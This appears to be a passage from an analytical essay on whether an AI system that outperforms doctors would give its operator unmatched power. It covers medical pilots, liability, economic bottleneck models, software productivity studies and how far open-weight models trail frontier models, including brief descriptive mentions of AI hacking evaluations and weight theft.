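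Using different models can still improve accuracy. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that, on all five reasoning tests, answers that several models agreed on were right more often than the answer one model gave most often. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that had written the pieces caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one.

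This is a problem for an operator whose system has no equal, because any independent model would be weaker, and only a copy or a closely related model would be good enough to check it.

People may be more useful for checking a model's work than their accuracy alone suggests, because they make mistakes for different reasons. A tired doctor may forget to look something up, while a model may invent a reference. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which doctors' errors differed more from models' errors than the models' errors differed from each other. This difference can disappear when doctors and models confer. In 58 cases from a trial they also cite, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% when it answered first. Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians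 to write down their own view before they see the model's.

When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture". As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each user and still leave society worse off than if users had made noisier, independent judgements.

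Kim and colleagues simulated this in hiring, with firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some were presumably unsuitable for the job, but anyone the models had misjudged had nowhere else to apply. A patient with an unusual illness could face the same problem if every hospital consulted one system, because a second opinion from another hospital would come from the same system. But an operator who discovered the error could correct it in every hospital at once, while teaching thousands of doctors takes years.

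### Licences, liability and patient data

Each American state licenses its own doctors, so an operator who wanted a system to prescribe nationwide would have to deal with fifty sets of rules. Utah's arrangement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions there, shows how much negotiation even a small permission takes. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the country's first state-approved programme to let AI legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract on safety and privacy.

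The permission covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians have to review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still checking the AI's work five months in. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So for every 100 requests, the AI recommended six or seven renewals that a doctor would not have approved. The sample was small, and the state has started an independent review.

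The AI was also authorised to act before it was settled what patient information it must have. Four months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy was still considering whether the AI must have access to the patient's existing health record (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

Liability for AI is even less settled, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that nobody has yet written the rules for it or for insurance. A patient injured by a prescription knows to sue the doctor who signed it, but if the AI decides alone, the hospital and the developer may each blame the other. Shared errors also make the risk harder to insure. An insurer can cover thousands of doctors because their mistakes mostly happen separately, but one bad update to a central system could injure patients in every hospital in the same week.

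Data protection law affects where the system can run. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection and restricts significant decisions about people made by software alone. Other rules keep certain data inside a country or limit its use to the purpose it was collected for. Normand and colleagues had to complete a data protection assessment before studying the English records. They then had five months' access inside a secure research environment, and every model they tested was open-weight.

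Such models suit secure environments because their weights can be copied to where the records are kept, so the records never have to leave. If hospitals required a commercial supplier to install its model on site in the same way, the model would get the information it needed, but the operator would give up some control.

### Agents that use ordinary software

These obstacles help explain why a system's use can trail far behind its abilities. The history of retailing suggests that such a gap can last for decades. Thirty years after Walmart began connecting its stores by satellite, retailers with fewer than 100 employees still took about a quarter of American retail spending, down from more than half in 1982.

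AI might spread faster than older software because it can adapt to its customers. Older software often needed a special connection to each hospital's records, while an agent that can read a screen and use a mouse could work with the programs staff already have. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes this ability. A hospital could then take on an agent much as it takes on a temporary doctor, by giving it a login and a short introduction.

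This is a good argument about the cost of connecting computers, and it should apply best to office work, where most of the facts are already on a screen and the result is a document. It is weaker for the woman with failing kidneys. An agent with a login still wouldn't know which tablets she had refused, and it wouldn't be licensed to prescribe. The agents in *PhysicianBench* had more structured access to the record than a screen provides, and the best of them failed at more than half the tasks. An agent that can press every button a doctor can is also hard to restrict to the safe ones, which gives a cautious hospital a reason to wait.

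An operator can avoid much of the delay by leaving the decision to a clinician. Normand and colleagues describe a trial at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where a model built into the record system warned staff of possible mistakes. Over almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, though patients did not report significantly better results. The model could be used at all these clinics without a licence to practise because clinicians still made the decisions and could ignore its warnings.

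## Why being better at every task may not be enough

The sufficiency premise implies that an AI system better than doctors at everything they do should greatly increase the medical care patients receive, once its operator has solved the problems of local knowledge and permission. Critics of the premise often draw on two economic arguments that are easy to confuse. The argument from comparative advantage is that people may still have work even if AI is better at all of it. The argument from bottlenecks is that output may rise little even if AI does most of the work.

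### Why a clinic might still hire a doctor

A worker has a comparative advantage at a task if they give up less other work than others would by doing it, even if others do it better. In an invented example, one AI chip can diagnose 20 patients an hour or counsel four, while a doctor can diagnose two or counsel two. The chip is ten times as productive as the doctor at diagnosis and twice as productive at counselling. But the clinic gives up five diagnoses for each patient the chip counsels and only one for each patient the doctor counsels, so the doctor has the comparative advantage in counselling.

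If the clinic has 30 hours of chip time a day and every patient needs both services, the AI can treat 100 patients alone. If doctors add 30 hours of counselling, the clinic can treat 150. If they spent those hours on diagnosis instead, it could treat only 110. The doctors are worse at both tasks but still useful, because chip time is scarce and counselling uses most of it.

An hour of a doctor's counselling saves the clinic half an hour of chip time, and an hour of diagnosis saves six minutes. The clinic wouldn't pay the doctor more for either hour than the chip time it saves is worth.

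| Price of an hour on the chip | Most it would pay for an hour of counselling | Most it would pay for an hour of diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | $200 | $40 |
| $100 | $50 | $10 |
| $20 | $10 | $2 |
| $2 | $1 | 20 cents |

If a doctor needs at least $30 an hour to live on, the clinic can hire her as a counsellor when chip time costs $100 an hour, but not when it costs $20. A higher cost of living has the same effect as cheaper chips. If rising rent and food prices meant she needed $60 an hour, she would lose the job even with chip time at $100. Her comparative advantage in counselling is the same in every row of the table, including the last, where chip time is priced at about what the equipment in Colossus 2 costs per chip.

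The economics writer Noah Smith gives a similar example in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In it, an AI's appointment with a patient is worth $1,000 and a human doctor's is worth $200, but the same computing power could produce electrical engineering worth $2,000, so it makes sense for the human to see the patient. Many technologists reply that computing power will become extremely cheap. Smith answers that its price depends on how valuable its best alternative use is, and that a society made rich by AI would keep finding more valuable uses.

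As Smith acknowledges, this works only if something limits the supply of AI without also limiting people. *Conversation with Noah Smith* includes the objection that anyone with resources to spare would do better to build chip factories than to employ humans. If manufacturers can add chips whenever chip time sells for more than it costs to provide, the price of chip time will fall towards that cost, and the clinic will move down the table. Smith doubts this will be easy, since the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. Demand for AI is currently growing faster than computing capacity, which supports his view for now.

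People and AI also compete for land and energy. Smith notes that horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but the city land and human effort they needed had become more valuable elsewhere. The owners of AI might likewise bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food, and Smith favours legal limits on data centres partly for this reason.

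### No floor under wages

Comparative advantage therefore does not guarantee a living wage. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that no law of economics ensures a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given amount.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* shows how wages could collapse in a standard model of the economy:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, and *K* is capital such as factories and roads. The exponents *a* and *b* describe how strongly output responds to labour and capital. Workers earn what one more unit of labour would add, which is *aAL*^(*a*−1)*K*^*b*. If AI can do everything workers do, deploying it has the same effect as adding workers. If *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.4, and AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 before anyone can add capital, output rises about 16-fold but the wage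 falls by 84%. If capital also grew a hundredfold, the wage would return to its original level.

The essay allows that AI could help build that capital and speed up innovation, so wages might rise for many years. Its author still guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The model shows that wages can collapse while the economy booms, but it doesn't produce those probabilities.

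People might also lose tasks at which they have the comparative advantage. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models a job as a series of steps and finds that a firm may give AI a step that suits people better if AI can then do several consecutive steps as one "chain". In the clinic, a doctor might need half an hour to read the AI's findings before each half-hour of counselling. She would then see one patient an hour instead of two, which would halve the value of her hour.

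Comparative advantage does little to limit the operator's power. The AI in the clinic can treat 100 patients without any doctors, and hiring doctors only increases the number of patients treated. In Epoch AI's model, the AI's owner may gain enormously while everyone else has a job that pays almost nothing.

### How a slow step limits the whole

The bottleneck argument applies to output directly. Suppose a job takes one day, and AI speeds up a share *s* of it by a factor of *k*. That share now takes *s*/*k* of a day and the rest still takes 1 − *s*, so:

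speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

An AI that does 80% of a job instantly makes the whole job at most five times as fast. Once AI is 100 times as fast as people at that 80%, speeding it up further adds almost nothing, but extending it to another 15% of the job raises the limit from five times as fast to 20 times. The formula can support either side because it predicts disappointing gains for a long time, and then very large ones as AI takes over the last few tasks.

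The same formula describes an organisation's output if people can move between tasks. An office that spends 80% of its hours on drafting could hand the drafting to AI, move all its staff to the other tasks and get five times as much done. It would gain less if the people who used to draft couldn't do the other tasks.

### Weak links

Amdahl's law assumes that a job needs its parts in fixed proportions. Economists use a more general model in which plenty of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how far it can do so. At zero, the inputs can't replace each other at all, and higher values mean that they can do so more easily. If AI multiplies the output of a share *s* of tasks by *k* and the other tasks stay as they were, then:

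total output = (s × k^((σ − 1)/σ) + 1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

When *σ* is 0.5, this is the same as Amdahl's law, but other values give very different results. The table shows a case where AI takes over tasks that account for 80% of costs.

| *σ* | Growth in output if AI multiplies those tasks by 100 | Limit, if AI multiplies them without end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 4.8 times | 5 times |
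| 0.9 | 32 times | About 2 million times |

The elasticity of substitution between tasks measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it is below one, tasks are "weak links", and total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. At one or above, this limit disappears. Much of the disagreement about AI and economic growth therefore depends on this elasticity, which nobody has measured well for the economy as a whole.

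In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a model of this kind, with *σ* below one, to study American growth since 1950. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950. Improving existing machines adds little, because people still do the other tasks at about the old speed. Automation raises productivity mainly by moving more tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines.

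They then simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. The paper is preliminary, and its history of which tasks firms automated comes from asking ChatGPT, a step they call heroic.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner. In the fastest of Jones's scenarios that the post discusses, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. The slow growth in these simulations therefore depends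 partly on an assumption about how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks, which the simulations can't test.

A weak link can do even more damage through mistakes than through delays. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model, the quality of the result is the product of the qualities of the tasks. If a treatment has ten steps and each goes right 95% of the time, the whole treatment goes right only about 60% of the time. If AI raises nine of the steps to 99.9%, the treatment succeeds about 94% of the time, and even perfecting those nine would raise that only to 95%.

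Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that people can concentrate on the tasks AI leaves them. A doctor who used to divide an hour between ten steps can spend all of it on the last one and do it better. Improving that step also becomes more valuable. If the other nine steps all go right 63% of the time, raising the last step's success rate by one percentage point raises the whole procedure's by 0.63 points. Once automation raises the 63% to 99%, the same improvement adds 0.99 points. Workers' income can therefore rise while AI takes over most of their tasks. For the same reason, Gans and Goldfarb think that indices which simply add up the tasks exposed to AI overstate how many jobs it will eliminate.

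### If computing can do all the essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the long run. He assumes that computing can eventually do every kind of work at a finite cost, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as is probably true of producing energy and food. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary, because the economy can keep growing without more of it.

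Restrepo explains why AI can't keep doing only some of the essential work while people do the rest. The work done by AI would keep expanding while the work done by people stayed fixed, so the human tasks would limit output. It would then be worth using some of the computing on those tasks, even if AI's comparative advantage was elsewhere. Eventually AI would do some of every bottleneck task, and output would grow as fast as computing.

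The clinic already works this way, because AI can do both of its tasks. Thirty hours of doctors' time is equivalent to 15 extra hours on the chip, which is a third of the clinic's combined resources. If the clinic had 3,000 chip-hours, the doctors would still add 50 patients a day, but the total would be about 10,000 and the doctors' share of the resources would be 0.5%. In Restrepo's model, people's share of national income falls towards zero for the same reason. Average wages can still be higher than before AI, but wages can't exceed the cost of the computing that would do the same work.

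Restrepo and Jones agree that large gains come once AI can do all the essential tasks, but they study different periods. Restrepo's result describes where the economy ends up, not how long it takes to get there, and he assumes computing can do physical work given enough energy and the right machines. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) finds in a related model that the last stretch is always slow, even when full automation is the eventual result. Restrepo's paper discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

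### Much more code, a few more releases

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. These stages include commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests (requests for colleagues to review changes and add them to the main program) and releases (versions packaged for users). In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier.

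| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of AI tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025 in four large marketplaces, although it hardly changed in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and more new apps failed to find even a modest audience.

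The researchers estimate from this pattern that *σ* between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next is 0.25. If that figure applied across the economy, most growth forecasts by AI companies would be far too high, but the researchers warn that it may not apply outside software. They also couldn't observe programs that companies write for internal use, or measure quality except through downloads and ratings. Some of the extra code may be longer than necessary, in which case AI sped up useful work by less than 17 times and the bottleneck was less severe. App use is also a poor measure of progress, because people have limited time for apps, however good the apps are.

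*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. The monthly average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 by April 2026. The researchers estimate that AI multiplied the average by about 1.46, though two stricter methods gave smaller effects that could have been due to chance. The gain was about 44% in newer code and 12% in older code, and the 12% could also have been due to chance.

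Human review quickly became a bottleneck for the extra code. Total pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company then gave much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that AI can relieve a bottleneck it creates. However, many defects would not lead to a reversal, and changes that are hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years.

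He and colleagues did not count releases, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts the drop between code and releases on GitHub. Both studies suggest that the stages people carry out after coding matter, but the company's experience suggests that AI will soon do some of them.

### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei anticipated the bottleneck argument. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, so economists would say the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei proposes similarly asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He lists five things that might limit how much or how quickly it helps.

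| Limiting factor | Example | How far intelligence might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Partly, by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells |
| Need for data | Physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them | Slowly, by helping to build a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | The paths of three bodies that attract one another are chaotic | Hardly at all |
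| Constraints from humans | Clinical trial rules, habits, governments | Partly, by making trials cheaper or less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

Amodei expects these factors to hold intelligence back severely at first and less over time, as AI finds ways around them. Biology is his main example. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually of a tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could multiply the rate of these discoveries by ten or more. He notes that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests that they come more from skill than from lucky experiments. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes. A shortage of insight explains that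 delay better than a shortage of equipment or time would.

These examples are evidence that intelligence brings high returns in finding new methods. They may make the returns elsewhere look higher than they are, because Amodei picked discoveries that succeeded, and many ideas that looked just as good at the time must have failed in the laboratory. An insight that took few resources can also depend on decades of expensive experiments by other people.

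### What the Manhattan Project spent its money on

In an October 2026 column in The Korea Times, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues that the United States has already tried putting a country of geniuses in one place. The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos gathered some of the world's best physicists to design the atomic bomb. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Mukunda cites, Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the bomb project's cost of almost $2 billion. About 80% went to the plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, told Congress in 1945 that scientists were essential to making the bomb but could not have made it alone.

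Under the cost formula, the bomb would have been only about 4% cheaper if Los Alamos had done its work instantly and for free. A rival power with better physicists but no uranium plants would have had no bomb. This is good evidence that a data centre full of weapons designers is not enough to give its owner weapons.

But a share of the cost is a poor measure of what intelligence contributed. In the O-ring model, a cheap step that fails still ruins the whole project. The plants in Tennessee and Washington also depended on scientists and engineers to invent ways to separate uranium and make plutonium on an industrial scale. Better ideas could have made the plants themselves much smaller. The project abandoned gas centrifuges, but later engineers made them work, and they enrich uranium with a small fraction of the electricity that the project's diffusion plant needed. But that improvement took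 many years of work on materials and machinery.

Mukunda also cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, who found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is a different reason for low returns, because new ideas get harder to find even when no other input is lacking. A data centre that could run millions of AI researchers might make up for this quite easily, provided chip research didn't also need more test factories.

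Mukunda acknowledges that Amodei asked the same question about bottlenecks two years earlier. They disagree mostly about speed. Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, while Mukunda thinks experiments on living things will prevent this.

### Whether AI could remove the bottlenecks

The table compares ways AI might get around its limits, using a hypothetical drug project. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with three spent on design and analysis, two on laboratory work and five on trials in people. Each row keeps the improvements from the rows above it.

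| Improvement | Years of design | Years in the laboratory | Years of trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| AI thinks 100 times faster | 0.03 | 2 | 5 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| Robots do laboratory work 4 times faster | 0.03 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Better methods shorten the trials to 3 years | 0.03 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

The whole project could be ten times as fast only if the trials took less than six months. That might be possible if AI found a blood test that reliably predicted whether patients would recover, but proving that the test works could take years.

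The number of new drugs could increase much more than the speed at which each one is developed. A hundred independent projects could run at once, and a company with better candidates would waste fewer trials on drugs that don't work. Amodei's prediction depends partly on work being done in parallel, because he thinks many major discoveries can be made independently of one another. Running all the trials would still require enough patients, laboratories and doctors.

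Robots are the most direct answer to a shortage of physical labour, and Amodei suggests that AI could in theory design its own. But existing factories would have to build the first ones. Epoch AI contrasts the supply of computing, which doubles every few years, with the American railway network, which would take enormous planning and slow permits to double. If robots could build most of the parts for more robots, the capacity for physical work might eventually grow much as computing has. Restrepo's long-run result depends on something like this, which no current system is close to achieving.

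Well-chosen experiments reduce the need for new equipment. An AI that chooses them well can learn from ten experiments what a less careful researcher learns from 100, which matters most when each experiment takes months. One commenter on Amodei's essay, in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts that anyone can be confident that a given bottleneck is unavoidable. That is fair for most of Amodei's factors, but the possibility of a shortcut is not evidence that AI will find one within a few years.

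Directing people is the quickest option, because the workers and their tools already exist. Amodei compares AI to a senior scientist who tells graduate students which experiments to run. If AI could do 80% of a project instantly, the whole project would go five times faster. If its directions also made the people doing the rest twice as productive, the project would go ten times faster. But people can refuse instructions or demand more money. Their bargaining position would be strong because, as Gans and Goldfarb argue, the last human steps become more valuable as AI improves the others. A government that already commands soldiers and builders would have an advantage over a company that has to hire them.

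Destruction may face fewer bottlenecks than construction. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) warns that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow its benefits, because damaging one link can stop the whole chain. Jones gives the example of a bad actor who uses an AI that is superhuman at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attacker would need to find only one flaw that the defenders had missed, and could do so without being able to run a bank or grow a virus.

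## Whether rivals would have the same capability

If only one country had an AI that was superhuman at hacking, it could threaten every bank in the world, but other countries with an equal system could find and repair the flaws it would exploit. The exclusivity premise, that nobody else has an equal system, depends on how quickly AI capability spreads and whether the leader can stay ahead.

### Ideas, weights, access and chips

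Rivals can obtain four different things, and each leaves them short of something.

| What spreads | How a rival gets it | What the rival still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Published papers, new staff, guesses from public hints | A trained model |
| Weights | The developer publishes them, or somebody steals them | Enough chips to run many instances, and the next version |
| Access | A subscription | Control, because the supplier can withdraw the service |
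| Computing power | Buying, renting or smuggling chips | A model worth running |

Ideas are the hardest thing to keep from rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers released similar models within months, and some used several times less computing power for training. Just learning that something is possible can persuade a rival to put a lot of effort into it.

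A rival that learned a method on the day it was released might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. They wouldn't need to if they could learn everything that works from papers and gossip. Staff and ideas also move towards the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

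Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Smaller models gained many of the skills of DeepSeek's R1 by training on about four billion tokens of its output. On a mathematics test, R1 scored 97.3%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 94.3%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9%. On hard science questions, the scores were 71.5%, 62.1% and 33.8%, so the smallest model kept much less of R1's ability in science than in mathematics. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

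Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026). The newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation contributed little, if anything, to Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July 2026. The dispute is hard to settle because outsiders can't see what data a developer used to train a model.

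A rival that stole the weights would have the model with no lag. Kimi K2.6's weights take up about 500 gigabytes, so a thief could copy them over a one-gigabit connection in just over an hour. A ten-megabit connection would take more than four days, so limiting how fast data can leave a building makes theft easier to catch. People with permission to use the weights can also leak them. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week.

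Access to a model can spread as fast as its developer is willing to sell it, and falling prices extend access to people who could never train a model themselves. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the best models within about a year.

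Computing power spreads most slowly, because it depends on manufacturing chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that the United States has recently also tightened its rules on renting them. Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed releases as a result. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do two quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for NVIDIA's Rubin. It reads its memory about a fifth as fast as Rubin. Memory speed often limits how fast a model can generate text, so the Huawei chip may be less far behind in practice than the 25-fold difference suggests.

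### How far others trail

Most estimates of a lag measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, calculated this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 using the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

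The estimated lag depends heavily on the word "significantly". The index scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months by this lenient rule, and six months when they required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher. The gap in ability averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

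*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only computer security. In October, Barry measured a newer model on a version of Epoch AI's index for the same field, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Newer estimates for general ability appear in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Raschka (2026).

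| Estimate, 2026 | Model and skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2, computer security | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3, general ability | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Open-weight models, understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
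| Barry, October | GLM-5.3, computer security | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, general ability | 6 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because a lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) had extended a trend line for one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin doubted the prediction because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months.

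These figures describe open-weight models, which mostly come from companies with far fewer chips than the leaders. The leading companies are much closer to each other. In Epoch AI's scores from the spring of 2026, OpenAI's best public model had 159 points, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. Their margins of error overlapped, so by these scores none of the four American companies had a clear lead in public models. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model, had 152.

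### Why the lag differs between skills

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested computer security, biology or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. K3's lag also depends on the index used. It was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis' index, which gives most of its weight to agents and short programming tasks, but about five months behind on Epoch AI's.

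Followers can catch up fastest on well-known tests, because they can see what to aim for. Distillation may add to this effect, since a student model can do well on the questions its developer chose but still lack the teacher model's wider knowledge.

AISI found that how far open-weight models lag also depends on the length of the task. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, Zhipu AI's open-weight model, did about as well as models released four months earlier. AISI then had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, so it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

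Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Axios notes that K3 appeared ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks measured other skills, so the results don't refute Amodei. In hacking tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder.

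A model that trails the leaders may still be good enough to do serious damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A criminal with that aim would not be held back by using a model half a year behind the best. Trailing models may also be good enough for useful work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue.

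A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. It can differ greatly from a backward-looking lag, which is the time since the leader was at the follower's level. scaling01 estimated in July that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, even though K3 was only about five months behind by the backward-looking measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have beaten that forecast. It matched Claude Fable 5.1 in November on the index Raschka used, and scaling01 puts Mythos Preview about level with the older Fable 5. However, Raschka and scaling01 used different indexes, so their results aren't directly comparable.

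### What a four-month lag is worth

According to scaling01, the best models' time horizon (the task length at which they succeed half the time) has been doubling about every four months in programming. If the lag is *L* and the doubling time is *D*, then:

leader's time horizon ÷ follower's time horizon = 2^(*L*/*D*)

With four months for both, the follower handles tasks half as long. If the leader has a 16-hour horizon, the follower's is eight hours.

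Suppose the leader also has ten times the computing power, so it can make 1,000 attempts while the follower makes 100. To compare their results, we need a rule for how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. We can invent a simple one, in which a model with horizon *h* succeeds in a fraction *h*/(*h* + *t*) of its attempts at a task of length *t*. The success rate is then 50% when the task is as long as the horizon.

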